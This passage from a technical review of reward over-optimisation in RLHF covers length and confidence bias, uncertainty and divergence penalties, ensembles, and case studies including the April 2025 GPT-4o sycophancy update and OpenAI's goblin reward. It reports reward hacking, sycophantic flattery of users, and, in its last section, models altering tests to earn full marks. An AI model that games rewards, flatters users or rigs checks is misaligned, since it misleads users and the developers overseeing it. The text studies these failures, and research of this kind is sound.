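In a second experiment they trained every layer, so the same text could have different feature scores after a step. The transmission term was on average 55% as large as the observed change for the five features that began with positive correlations, and 2% as large for the five that began with negative correlations. One feature became less active over the first three steps even though training favoured answers that contained it, because selection raised its average by about 0.10 while transmission lowered it by about 0.15.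 The linear theory assumes that an answer's features stay fixed, which holds for length but not for a model's own activations.

The estimates were also less reliable over longer gaps. When Soubki and colleagues treated the first three steps as one, a few answers with a very large ω dominated the average, so 512 samples carried about as much information as 6 to 12 ordinary ones. Fresh samples from both versions of the model confirmed the opposing signs for that feature.

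### Removing one feature from a reward

A developer who finds that a reward favours length can try to subtract it. Lamparth and colleagues study this step for any feature. They first define how much a proxy reward relies on each feature over a fixed set of test answers:

g = G⁻¹ × (average of φ × proxy reward),

where the Gram matrix G is the average of φφᵀ over the same answers. If the features have a mean of zero, G is their covariance matrix. The formula is the one for least-squares weights, so g describes the best linear approximation to the proxy.

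The inverse matrix G⁻¹ separates the weights of features that vary together. Suppose the proxy has weights of 0.70 on quality and 0.30 on length, and the two features have a correlation of 0.95. The proxy then has a covariance of 0.985 with quality and 0.965 with length, so the features look almost equally important. Multiplying these covariances by G⁻¹ recovers the weights of 0.70 and 0.30.

To remove feature i, the developer subtracts g_i φ_i from the reward. On the test answers, the new reward has no linear reliance on that feature, and its reliance on every other feature is unchanged. If the proxy is not exactly linear, its reliance on each feature can be different on the answers of an optimised policy.

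### A length penalty that raised confidence

Lamparth and colleagues tested a simple version of this correction by training a 3-billion-parameter language model against an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted a fixed penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens of the answer from the reward, and trained four models with each penalty for 600 steps of GRPO.

| Measurement after training | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
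|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks for free-form answers | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the correction a success. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the changes.

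Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They attribute it to optimisation pressure moving from length to a correlated feature, confidence. They point out that penalising length discourages hedging and reward models score confidence favourably.

The linear theory suggests a simpler explanation. With normally distributed features and a fixed KL penalty, removing a weight w on length changes the average of any other feature by

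−(w/β) × its covariance with length over the reference policy's answers.

The proxy's weight on confidence does not appear in this expression. If hedged answers are longer, penalising length makes answers more confident even when the reward model gives confidence no weight. The runs without a length penalty fit this explanation at least as well, since the reward model alone did not make the policy more confident. Lamparth and colleagues did not report how length and confidence varied together in the policy's answers, so the experiment can't show whether this explanation is right.

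It also doesn't show that a correctly sized penalty would have done the same damage. The penalties were fixed amounts rather than the estimated reliance g, so they may have been too strong. At 8 points per 100 tokens, shortening an answer by 34 tokens gains 2.7 points. TriviaQA accuracy could be lower partly because shorter responses left less room to work towards the answer.

Other features may be connected to length in a similar way. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were on average 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore favour sycophancy, but it produced no statistically significant change in sycophancy in the GRPO experiment.

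### Why a fixed test can't detect the substitution

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. The result covers ranking accuracy, correlation with length and any combination of such scores, and it holds even if the developers know the true reward of every test answer.

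The proof keeps the test answers, the rewards and the correction the same, and varies only the reference policy. The covariance formula above shows why this is enough. Suppose the true reward is accuracy, the correction removes a weight of 0.30 on length, β is 1, and each feature has a variance of 1 under every reference policy. Four reference policies then give four outcomes.

| Correlation of length with accuracy | Correlation of length with confidence | Change in length | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Outcome |
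|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.30 | +0.15 | 0 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.30 | +0.15 | +0.15 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.30 | −0.15 | +0.15 | Substitution |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.15 | 0 | Overcorrection |

Length falls by the same amount every time. The outcome depends on the correlations in the reference policy's answers, and a test set from another source provides no information about them. The proof shows that such a test can fail, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

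Lamparth and colleagues also found practical failures when they re-tested a published method that adjusts scores for length after training. On a set of general instructions, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models. That correlation was calculated over the answers to all the prompts together, but a policy chooses among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four most advanced reward models tended to score shorter answers higher after the adjustment, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. When the researchers used the adjusted rewards to pick the best of several answers, win rates rose in two cases and fell in two others.

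The remedy is to optimise a policy against the reward before and after the correction, by best-of-n sampling or a short training run, and compare the outputs. A second theorem states that the changes in true reward and in the other spurious features are enough to identify which of the four outcomes occurred. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those changes define the outcomes. The changes are hard to measure because the developer needs some measure of true reward on the policy's own outputs, and an untracked feature could still have absorbed the bias.

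For this reason, Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two or more unrelated reference policies. They also recommend reporting the reward's overall scale, because a correction that shrinks all the scores has the same effect as a stronger KL penalty.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published correction methods, and none came with the evidence needed to confirm success. For five of them, true reward fell in at least one setting. Two of those falls came from the team's re-tests, one of them on a method that some of the team had helped to develop. Another 12 papers reported a gain in true reward on a policy's outputs but did not track the other spurious features, and the remaining 13 did not measure true reward on those outputs. Many of these methods may work well, but their published tests could not have revealed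 a substitution.

### Rewarding the look of a legal answer

The studies discussed so far concern features that a reward does not target or that a developer tries to remove. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, instead rewarded a model only for surface features. Their reward counted legal citations, legal jargon and words, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. They expressed each count in standard deviations from the original model's average and capped it at three. Because the reward was hand-written, it had no fitting error.

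They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on yes-or-no questions from 16 legal reasoning tasks, and tested it on 320 new ones.

| Measurement | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per answer | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per answer | 107 | 193 |
| Questions with a readable yes or no | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Questions answered correctly | 50.0% | 7.2% |

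During training the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. Sahoo and Shenk defined the true reward as +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. On the 320 test questions it averaged 0.10 before training and 0.03 afterwards. The drop was small because the model had been guessing before training, and guessing scores only slightly more than not answering. Whether this counts as severe over-optimisation therefore depends on the choice of true reward. Training changed the signed score little, but it made the model almost useless to a user who needs an answer.

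The cause may be partly mechanical, because the instructions asked for the yes or no at the end and answers could not exceed 256 tokens. The reward for length continued up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold. By the end of training, answers averaged 256 tokens, so many were probably cut off before the yes or no. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing itself, and suggest testing it with a higher limit. The model was right on 66% of the 35 or so questions it did answer, but on only one of five in a smaller test set. These results come from a single model trained with one random seed.

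Although length had the smallest weight, it changed the most, by 1.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.7 for legal terms and 0.6 for citations. A likely reason is that citations were rare at the start. GRPO learns from differences among the eight answers to each prompt, and most groups probably contained no citation, whereas answer lengths always varied.

Sahoo and Shenk also designed a score to detect answers that merely look authoritative. They built it from the same three features, but in practice it depended almost entirely on length. During training it rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. It then hardly varied between answers, so it could no longer help separate right answers from wrong ones.

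## Experiments with penalties for uncertain or distant rewards

A developer has to know that a feature is spurious before subtracting it from a reward. Other remedies don't require this knowledge. Some lower the reward wherever the comparisons leave the score uncertain, and others keep the policy close to the outputs of the reference policy.

### A penalty from the covariance of last-layer features

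Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, turned the pessimistic estimate into a training method for language models, called AdvPO. After fitting the reward model, they compute

M = λI + the sum of φφᵀ over all chosen and rejected answers,

where φ is the last-layer activations and λ is a small constant that makes M invertible. The uncertainty of an answer's score is then

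U = b √(φᵀ M⁻¹ φ),

where b sets the width of the confidence interval. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide network. The method is cheap, because it uses one reward model and inverts M only once.

M describes individual answers, whereas Σ_D describes the differences within labelled pairs. Suppose the two answers in every labelled pair have the same length, but some prompts need much longer answers than others. Length then varies a lot in M, so it counts as well covered under U, although the comparisons contain no information about its weight.

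AdvPO scores the policy by its pessimistic value, with M in place of Σ_D and a KL penalty added. It maximises

θ̂ᵀg − b √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here g is the average features of the policy's answers minus those of a set of acceptable reference answers. The penalty applies to the average shift, as in the tighter of the two guarantees that Xiong and colleagues proved. If half the policy's answers are one unit longer than the reference answers and half are one unit shorter, the average length is the same and AdvPO subtracts nothing for it, whereas a penalty on each answer would lower the reward for both halves.

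In a test with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and 7-billion-parameter proxies, U rose as the gap between proxy and gold scores widened. Disagreement among three smaller reward models tracked the gap less reliably, especially on summaries. The gold score fell late in ordinary PPO training, while AdvPO kept it high at a small KL divergence.

Zhang and colleagues then trained on human preferences and had GPT-4 and human labellers compare the answers. The table shows AdvPO's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points.

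| Opponent | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | +11 | +57 |
| PPO with reference answers | +10 | +16 |
| AdvPO without reference answers | +6 | +57 |
| The same uncertainty, penalised answer by answer | +11.5 | +37 |
| Ensemble of three smaller reward models | +12.5 | +57 |

Ordinary PPO already includes a KL penalty in its objective, so the first row shows the gain over a plain KL penalty. The second row better estimates what the covariance term adds, because both methods use the reference answers. On summaries, the choice of reference answers mattered at least as much as the penalty, which fits the earlier point that a poor baseline limits how useful pessimism can be. These comparisons are between finished policies, and a stricter test would compare policies at equal KL divergence.

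### Ensembles and the errors their members share

An ensemble estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models from the same pretrained model on the same comparisons, varying only the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the data. They combined the scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

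The experiments used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, with 25% of the labels flipped in some runs to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the ensembles' final gold scores were higher than those of single models, by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. Averaging the ensemble's rewards still led to over-optimisation with noisy labels, but the two conservative rules prevented it. Under PPO, the conservative rules needed a KL coefficient of 0.01 to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed 0.2, which substantially reduced its performance.

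The linear theory suggests that such an ensemble will miss errors that all its members share. In the two-feature example, members that start from random weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 all give length a weight of about 0.30 after 20 steps of gradient descent, with a standard deviation of only 0.004. Stopping early biases every member in the same direction, so they agree on a wrong weight. They also share the noise in the labels. If they trained a linear layer on fixed features to convergence, and the loss had a single minimum, they would agree exactly. The members in the experiment trained all their layers, which leaves more room for useful disagreement.

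In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how sharing a pretrained base model affects agreement between reward models. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons but diverged on answers selected by optimisation. When one reward model picked the best of several answers, reward models from the same pretraining run rated its picks more highly than those from other runs did. Two reward models from different runs disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

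| Reward used to choose summaries (3 billion parameters) | Win rate over the initial policy |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with a shared pretrained base | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with five different pretrained bases | 90.0% |

A likely reason is that pretraining determines most of what the features can distinguish. Members with the same base start from the same φ, so a distinction missing from one is probably missing from all, and they extrapolate to unfamiliar answers in similar ways.

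Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models did not eliminate over-optimisation. In one dataset, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained a list, but after reinforcement learning against such an ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's answers did. Summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member can be wrong in the same way.

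A formula in the work of Afrin and Shihab gives the cost of shared errors. If J judges have errors of variance σ² with an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

In one of their audits, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8. The true figure may be higher, given the noise in reference scores described earlier. An error that all the judges share doesn't make them disagree, so a variance penalty can't correct for it. When five judges chose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems, none of the more elaborate rules reliably beat the plain mean. However, the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so small differences would have been hard to detect.

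Later work has mostly reduced the computation needed to estimate the uncertainty or changed how training uses it. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, weight each answer's contribution to the KL penalty by the variance of its scores from ten reward models, so the policy changes least where the scores are least certain. In a simulation with very unequal variances, the average return stayed at 4.64 and its standard deviation fell from 0.13 to 0.04. The weighting made little difference when the variances were nearly equal.

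*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) puts ten linear layers on one frozen model, with 20,480 trainable weights in total. This is close to the linear case above, so if the ten layers are trained on the same comparisons, their disagreement depends partly on how long training lasts. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of small adapters, which also change the layers beneath, resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear layers. The linear theory would suggest this result, although AdvPO beat an adapter ensemble by 46.5 points on dialogue and 68 on summaries.

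*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains a single model, rather than an ensemble, to predict a distribution of scores, and subtracts a multiple of its uncertainty from the reward during reinforcement learning. One version of the adjusted reward in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* assumes an adversary who can distort the distribution, subject to a KL penalty. If the scores are normally distributed, the worst case for the reward is the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which is one of the rules that Coste and colleagues had tried.

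More caution early in training isn't always safer. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models held closer to their reference policy during training on fixed data exploited the reward more in later online training.

### Penalties based on the correlation between proxy and true reward

The methods so far need an estimate of where the reward model is wrong. *Correlated Proxies* needs only one number, the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward over the outputs of the reference policy. Let p be the gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

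(1/r) × (p − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

The χ² divergence is the average of π/π_ref − 1 over the new policy's outputs. It penalises rare outputs far more heavily than KL divergence does. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, making one-in-a-billion answers a million times as likely barely increased the KL divergence, but it increases the χ² divergence by about 1,000. The bound needs only finite variances, so it covers that example too.

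The resulting algorithm maximises the proxy reward minus λ√χ². In the theory, λ equals √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so a weaker correlation means a stronger penalty. In tasks with many steps, the method compares the states and actions that the two policies visit, because small changes in action can add up. For example, a controller might give a diabetic patient only slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy would, and still leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A second network estimates the ratio of visits by learning to tell the two policies' visits apart, and PPO uses its output to compute the penalty.

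The tests covered four simulations and a language model trained with a small reward model, with a larger one supplying the true reward. The table gives the median true reward across five runs at the best penalty strength. Penalties on visits and on actions are equivalent for the language model because it gives single answers.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visits | χ² on visits |
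|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same | 16.94 |

Penalising visits made the larger difference in the pandemic and glucose tasks. For the language model, the χ² penalty scored 0.13 points higher than the KL penalty, which is less than the spread between KL runs. The penalty strengths were chosen using the true reward, so a developer could not have tuned them this way.

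### Optimising against the worst correlated reward

A single correlation is consistent with many true rewards. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst of them. Any such reward, once standardised, equals r times the standardised proxy plus √(1 − r²) times another reward that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The policy raises the proxy by p, and the uncorrelated part can fall by at most √(χ² − p²). The gain in true reward is therefore at least

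r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²).

No better guarantee is possible for a given policy from r alone, but this bound is positive for exactly the same policies as the bound in *Correlated Proxies*, those with p above √((1 − r²) χ²). This is also the 90-degree condition behind the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues, except that here covariance under the reference policy defines the angles.

Because the worst reward may be implausible, Liu and colleagues add a version that requires the reward to be linear in known features. They whiten the features first and allow only non-negative weights. If the weights may have either sign and the proxy is also linear, the same argument gives the same bound with gᵀ Σ_ref⁻¹ g in place of χ², where g is the shift in average features. The table shows all three bounds for normally distributed features, a proxy with r = 0.9, and the best policy for that proxy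 at each divergence.

| KL divergence (nats) | Bound in *Correlated Proxies* | Bound of Liu and colleagues | Bound for linear rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 1.27 |
| 2 | −1.32 | −1.27 | 1.80 |

The guaranteed gain keeps growing under the linear assumption, but without it the guarantee disappears at about 1.4 nats, because the worst-case reward can then be low specifically for things the reference policy rarely does.

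Liu and colleagues used the same five environments, but their reference policies scored differently, so these figures can't be compared with the earlier ones. Their main comparison is with the χ² method, which they also ran with more training for the network that estimates the ratio of visits.

| True reward | Reference policy | χ² penalty | χ² penalty, better ratio estimate | Worst-case training | Linear worst-case training |
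|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −675 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.1 | −11.0 | −9.9 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | – |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | – |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 | – |

Worst-case training produced less true reward than the χ² penalty in three environments and more in two, pandemic and glucose. The better ratio estimate accounts for nearly all of the improvement in those two. An ensemble, tested only on the language model, reached 16.12.

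The method raised the worst-case reward, as designed, from about −19,600 to −268 in traffic and from −27.5 to −1.7 in glucose, on a scale where the reference policy scores zero. In the tomato task, the better-trained χ² version did even better on the outputs that the reference policy covers. But all these worst-case values were still negative, so the method did not guarantee an improvement on the reference policy in any environment.

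The linear version came closer, with a worst case of +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic task if the true reward used only the proxy's features. These fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when Liu and colleagues switched to the features of the true reward, such as commuting time and the political cost of a lockdown, because the guarantee doesn't cover features that the proxy leaves out.

### Distance in a reward model's latent space

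The quantity gᵀ Σ_ref⁻¹ g in the linear bound is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts a shift as larger when it lies along a weak direction. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues apply such a distance to each answer. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses an answer into a vector s, and its loss penalises information in s that does not help to predict preferences. During reinforcement learning they subtract a multiple of

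D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of s over the reference policy's answers.

The distance penalty penalises unusual answers, whether or not their scores are uncertain. In the two-feature example, the padded answer from the earlier table lies at a distance of 38. Like the pessimistic estimate, the penalty also discourages better answers of the same length.

For normally distributed features, shifting the average by a distance D requires a KL divergence of at least D²/2 nats, so the KL and distance penalties limit such shifts similarly. But KL divergence also includes changes in wording that don't affect the features. Miao and colleagues argue that this makes the usual KL penalty too restrictive. They had GPT-4 compare answers from a policy trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty against those from three alternatives. The figures are wins minus losses,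 in percentage points.

| Opponent | Llama 2, helpfulness | Llama 2, harmlessness | Mistral, helpfulness | Mistral, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM, no penalty | +4 | +23 | +12 | +22 |
| InfoRM with KL penalty | +44 | +6 | +35 | +6 |
| Standard reward model with KL penalty | +57 | +27 | +67 | +25 |

With the reward model held fixed, the distance penalty beat the KL penalty by a wide margin on helpfulness and a narrow one on harmlessness. The larger margins in the last row include the effect of changing the reward model.

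GPT-4 also labelled the answers that showed signs of reward hacking, and these had much larger distances than the rest. Miao and colleagues did not see this pattern in the latent space of a standard reward model, so the result may not carry over to ordinary last-layer features. If the latent vectors are normally distributed, about 1% of reference answers should exceed a known distance threshold, and Miao and colleagues treat a much larger share among the policy's answers as a reason to stop training.

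*UMM-RM* describes another approach, which regularises the reward model's hidden states and also keeps training the model to generate text, improving its accuracy on unfamiliar data. Shrinking the hidden states can't by itself improve conditioning, because if every feature shrinks by the same factor, κ stays the same and larger weights can restore the old scores. A firm limit on both features and weights would still help against heavy-tailed errors.

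### Choosing comparisons to fill weak directions

Besides using penalties to keep a policy away from weak directions, one can choose comparisons that make those directions less weak. Statisticians call this optimal design. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that, with d features, some mixture of the available pairs brings the multiplier √(δᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ δ) down to at most √d for every available pair, which is the lowest bound that any mixture can guarantee.

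Suppose the features are quality and length, and the available pairs either differ by one unit of both or trade a unit of one for a unit of the other. An equal mixture gives a multiplier of 1.4 for both kinds, compared with 1.0 and 6.3 respectively in the original data. Precision therefore falls slightly along the strong direction and improves greatly along the weak one. A developer still has to find answers that differ in the required way, and labellers have to judge them reliably.

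The evidence from language models is limited and discouraging, though it concerns a cruder rule, which picks the comparisons on which an ensemble disagrees. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which this rule did no better than random choice. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they shared a pretrained model, as Eisenstein and colleagues note. A pilot by Afrin and Shihab with three training seeds was too small to show whether there was a benefit. Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing comparisons using their covariance-based measure of uncertainty, which is closer to optimal design, but they leave this to future work.

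### A direct test of conditioning

None of these experiments varies the eigenvalues of a reward model's feature covariance while holding everything else fixed. Such a test could use a frozen reward model and define the gold reward as a linear function of its last-layer features with known weights. The features would then contain everything needed to represent the gold reward exactly.

One set of runs would change only the feature coordinates, by multiplying the features by an invertible matrix. This can raise κ, the condition number of the feature covariance, from 10 to 100,000 without changing which rewards the model can represent or which reward minimises the unpenalised loss. Each version of the reward model would be trained by plain gradient descent, once for a fixed number of steps and once to convergence. If a large κ lowered the optimised policy's gold score after a fixed number of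 steps but not at convergence, slow fitting would be the cause.

Another set of experiments would vary the comparison data. The experimenter would draw datasets of equal size from a large labelled pool, some with feature differences spread evenly over the directions and others with differences concentrated in a few. A reward model would be fitted to each dataset until convergence. The datasets should also have similar average margins, since margins affect how much information each comparison provides. Any remaining differences in the gold score would then come from coverage.

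The choice of policy matters as much as the choice of reward. When the comparisons and the policy's answers come from the same source, a KL penalty should hide most of the effect, as it did in the two-feature example. The test should therefore include policies whose answers come from a different source than the comparisons, and some runs with no KL penalty.

The same setup could show whether covariance penalties work for the reason their theory gives. The experimenter would replace M⁻¹ in AdvPO with the identity matrix, or keep its eigenvalues and assign them to random directions. If the resulting policies did as well as those trained with the original M⁻¹, the benefit would come from staying close to the reference answers rather than from avoiding weak directions.

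Starting with best-of-n sampling would take the least compute. Coste and colleagues used about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. If the reward model is frozen except for its last layer, every version of the experiment could reuse one such set of answers and features.

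## Observations of deployed language models

Developers rarely publish the reward models behind their products, so outsiders mostly see the behaviour that training produced. The same behaviour can come from a learned reward that fits its data badly, a learned reward that fits flawed data well, or a hand-written rule. OpenAI has publicly explained two cases in which a reward signal had unwanted effects.

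### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several weighted reward signals. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the user ratings probably added to the shift towards sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published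 on 29 April, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

A new signal can reverse an incentive even if every existing signal stays the same. Suppose the primary reward takes off 0.2 points for each unit of agreeableness, and the ratings signal adds 0.4. If the ratings have a share w of the total weight, the combined reward for each unit is

−0.2(1 − w) + 0.4w.

This is −0.08 when w is 20% and +0.10 when w is 50%, and it changes sign when w is one third. OpenAI did not publish the real weights.

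OpenAI does not say whether the ratings signal was a learned reward, but it probably was, because no user had rated the new answers that the model wrote during training. OpenAI's explanation mainly concerns what users' ratings favour, and a better-conditioned fit would only have reproduced that preference more accurately. Slow fitting along a weak direction might also have contributed, but neither account contains evidence about it. Sycophancy alone does not establish whether it did, because sycophancy also appeared in the hint experiment, where the reward contained no mistake.

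OpenAI's tests before the release mostly missed the model's sycophancy. Results on fixed datasets generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward. A policy that had learned to please raters would therefore do well on both the test and the reward, much as the members of an ensemble agree on an error they share.

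Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The rollback undid all the changes together, so it doesn't show which of them caused the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a training run without the ratings signal. It also published no measure of true reward during training, so outsiders can't tell whether more optimisation made the model worse or whether the combined reward favoured sycophancy from the start.

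### A reward that favoured goblins

The second case involves a narrower feature. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) links this usage to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as any other response.

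OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This is good evidence that training on that reward would make creatures more common, but it doesn't show that the reward responded to the words themselves. Answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the creatures could have spread by hitchhiking on that playfulness. Replacing only the creature words and scoring the answers again would separate the two explanations.

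It is also unclear whether this reward was learned. OpenAI calls it a reward signal, whereas *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls it a reward model. It could have been a model fitted to examples of playful writing, or a general language model instructed to grade playfulness. Slow fitting of the reward along a weak direction could have produced the error only in the first case.

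Training rewarded the habit only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without it. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop, because it had reused model outputs as training examples and found many goblins and gremlins among the examples for GPT-5.5. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, to suppress mentions of the creatures.

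### What an open reward model rewards

Researchers can test a published reward model more directly. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compares a 435-million-parameter reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant with an earlier version that had not yet been trained on Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

GPT-4 Turbo labelled every text in the dataset for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the intended targets. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive tone, were features that a reward model might learn by accident. Revel and colleagues then fitted the reward model's score as

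score = a constant for the prompt + the sum of β × feature,

where each feature is 1 if the text has it and 0 if not. They call β the feature imprint. It estimates how many points a feature adds when the other measured features stay the same.

Training on the comparisons raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81, which is still almost 40% of the imprint of harmlessness. The later model's scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. The change in imprints resembles the two-feature example, in which gradient descent slowly moved weight from length to quality. But the two versions of the model differ in their data as well as their training time, so the result can't show that more steps would have reduced the weight on eloquence further.

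The later model still disagreed with the human choice in 26% of the pairs. The table groups the pairs by whether each version agreed with people, and also shows how often GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people when it had a preference.

| Earlier version | Later version | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Agreed | 48% | 86% |
| Disagreed | Agreed | 26% | 74% |
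| Disagreed | Disagreed | 18% | 34% |
| Agreed | Disagreed | 8% | 47% |

Where both versions disagreed with the human labels, GPT-4 Turbo usually did too. Some of those labels may be mistakes, or the models may share a bias. GPT-4 Turbo rated 73% of all pairs as equal in both helpfulness and harmlessness, so many of the comparisons probably contain little information about either.

Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with people fell from 74% to 71%. Of the five features they tracked, only positive tone had a statistically significant effect. When the preferred answer became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by 13%.

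This method leaves out the directions that matter most for conditioning. Before fitting, Revel and colleagues followed standard practice and dropped every feature with a variance inflation factor above 5. The factor is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the feature's variance that the other features explain. In the two-feature example, quality and length each have a factor of 10.3. If an analyst dropped length, the regression would give quality a weight of 0.985 instead of 0.70, and the results would no longer show the reward's reliance on length.

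Neither OpenAI's three accounts nor Revel and colleagues report the eigenvalues of a reward model's feature covariance. Anyone could compute them over the labelled pairs for the OpenAssistant model, since its weights and comparisons are public, but only the developer can do so for a closed model. Even then, one would have to compare the eigenvalues with the covariance of the policy's own answers to see whether a weak direction mattered.

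### Cheating on programmed checks

Many current reports of reward hacking involve a written check, such as a test that a program has to pass. If a model earns full marks by altering the test, the proxy has failed. A better-conditioned fit can't help, because a written check has no fitted weights, so the developer has to fix the check or detect the cheating. The covariance of the policy's own features may still affect how quickly the policy learns to exploit the loophole during training.

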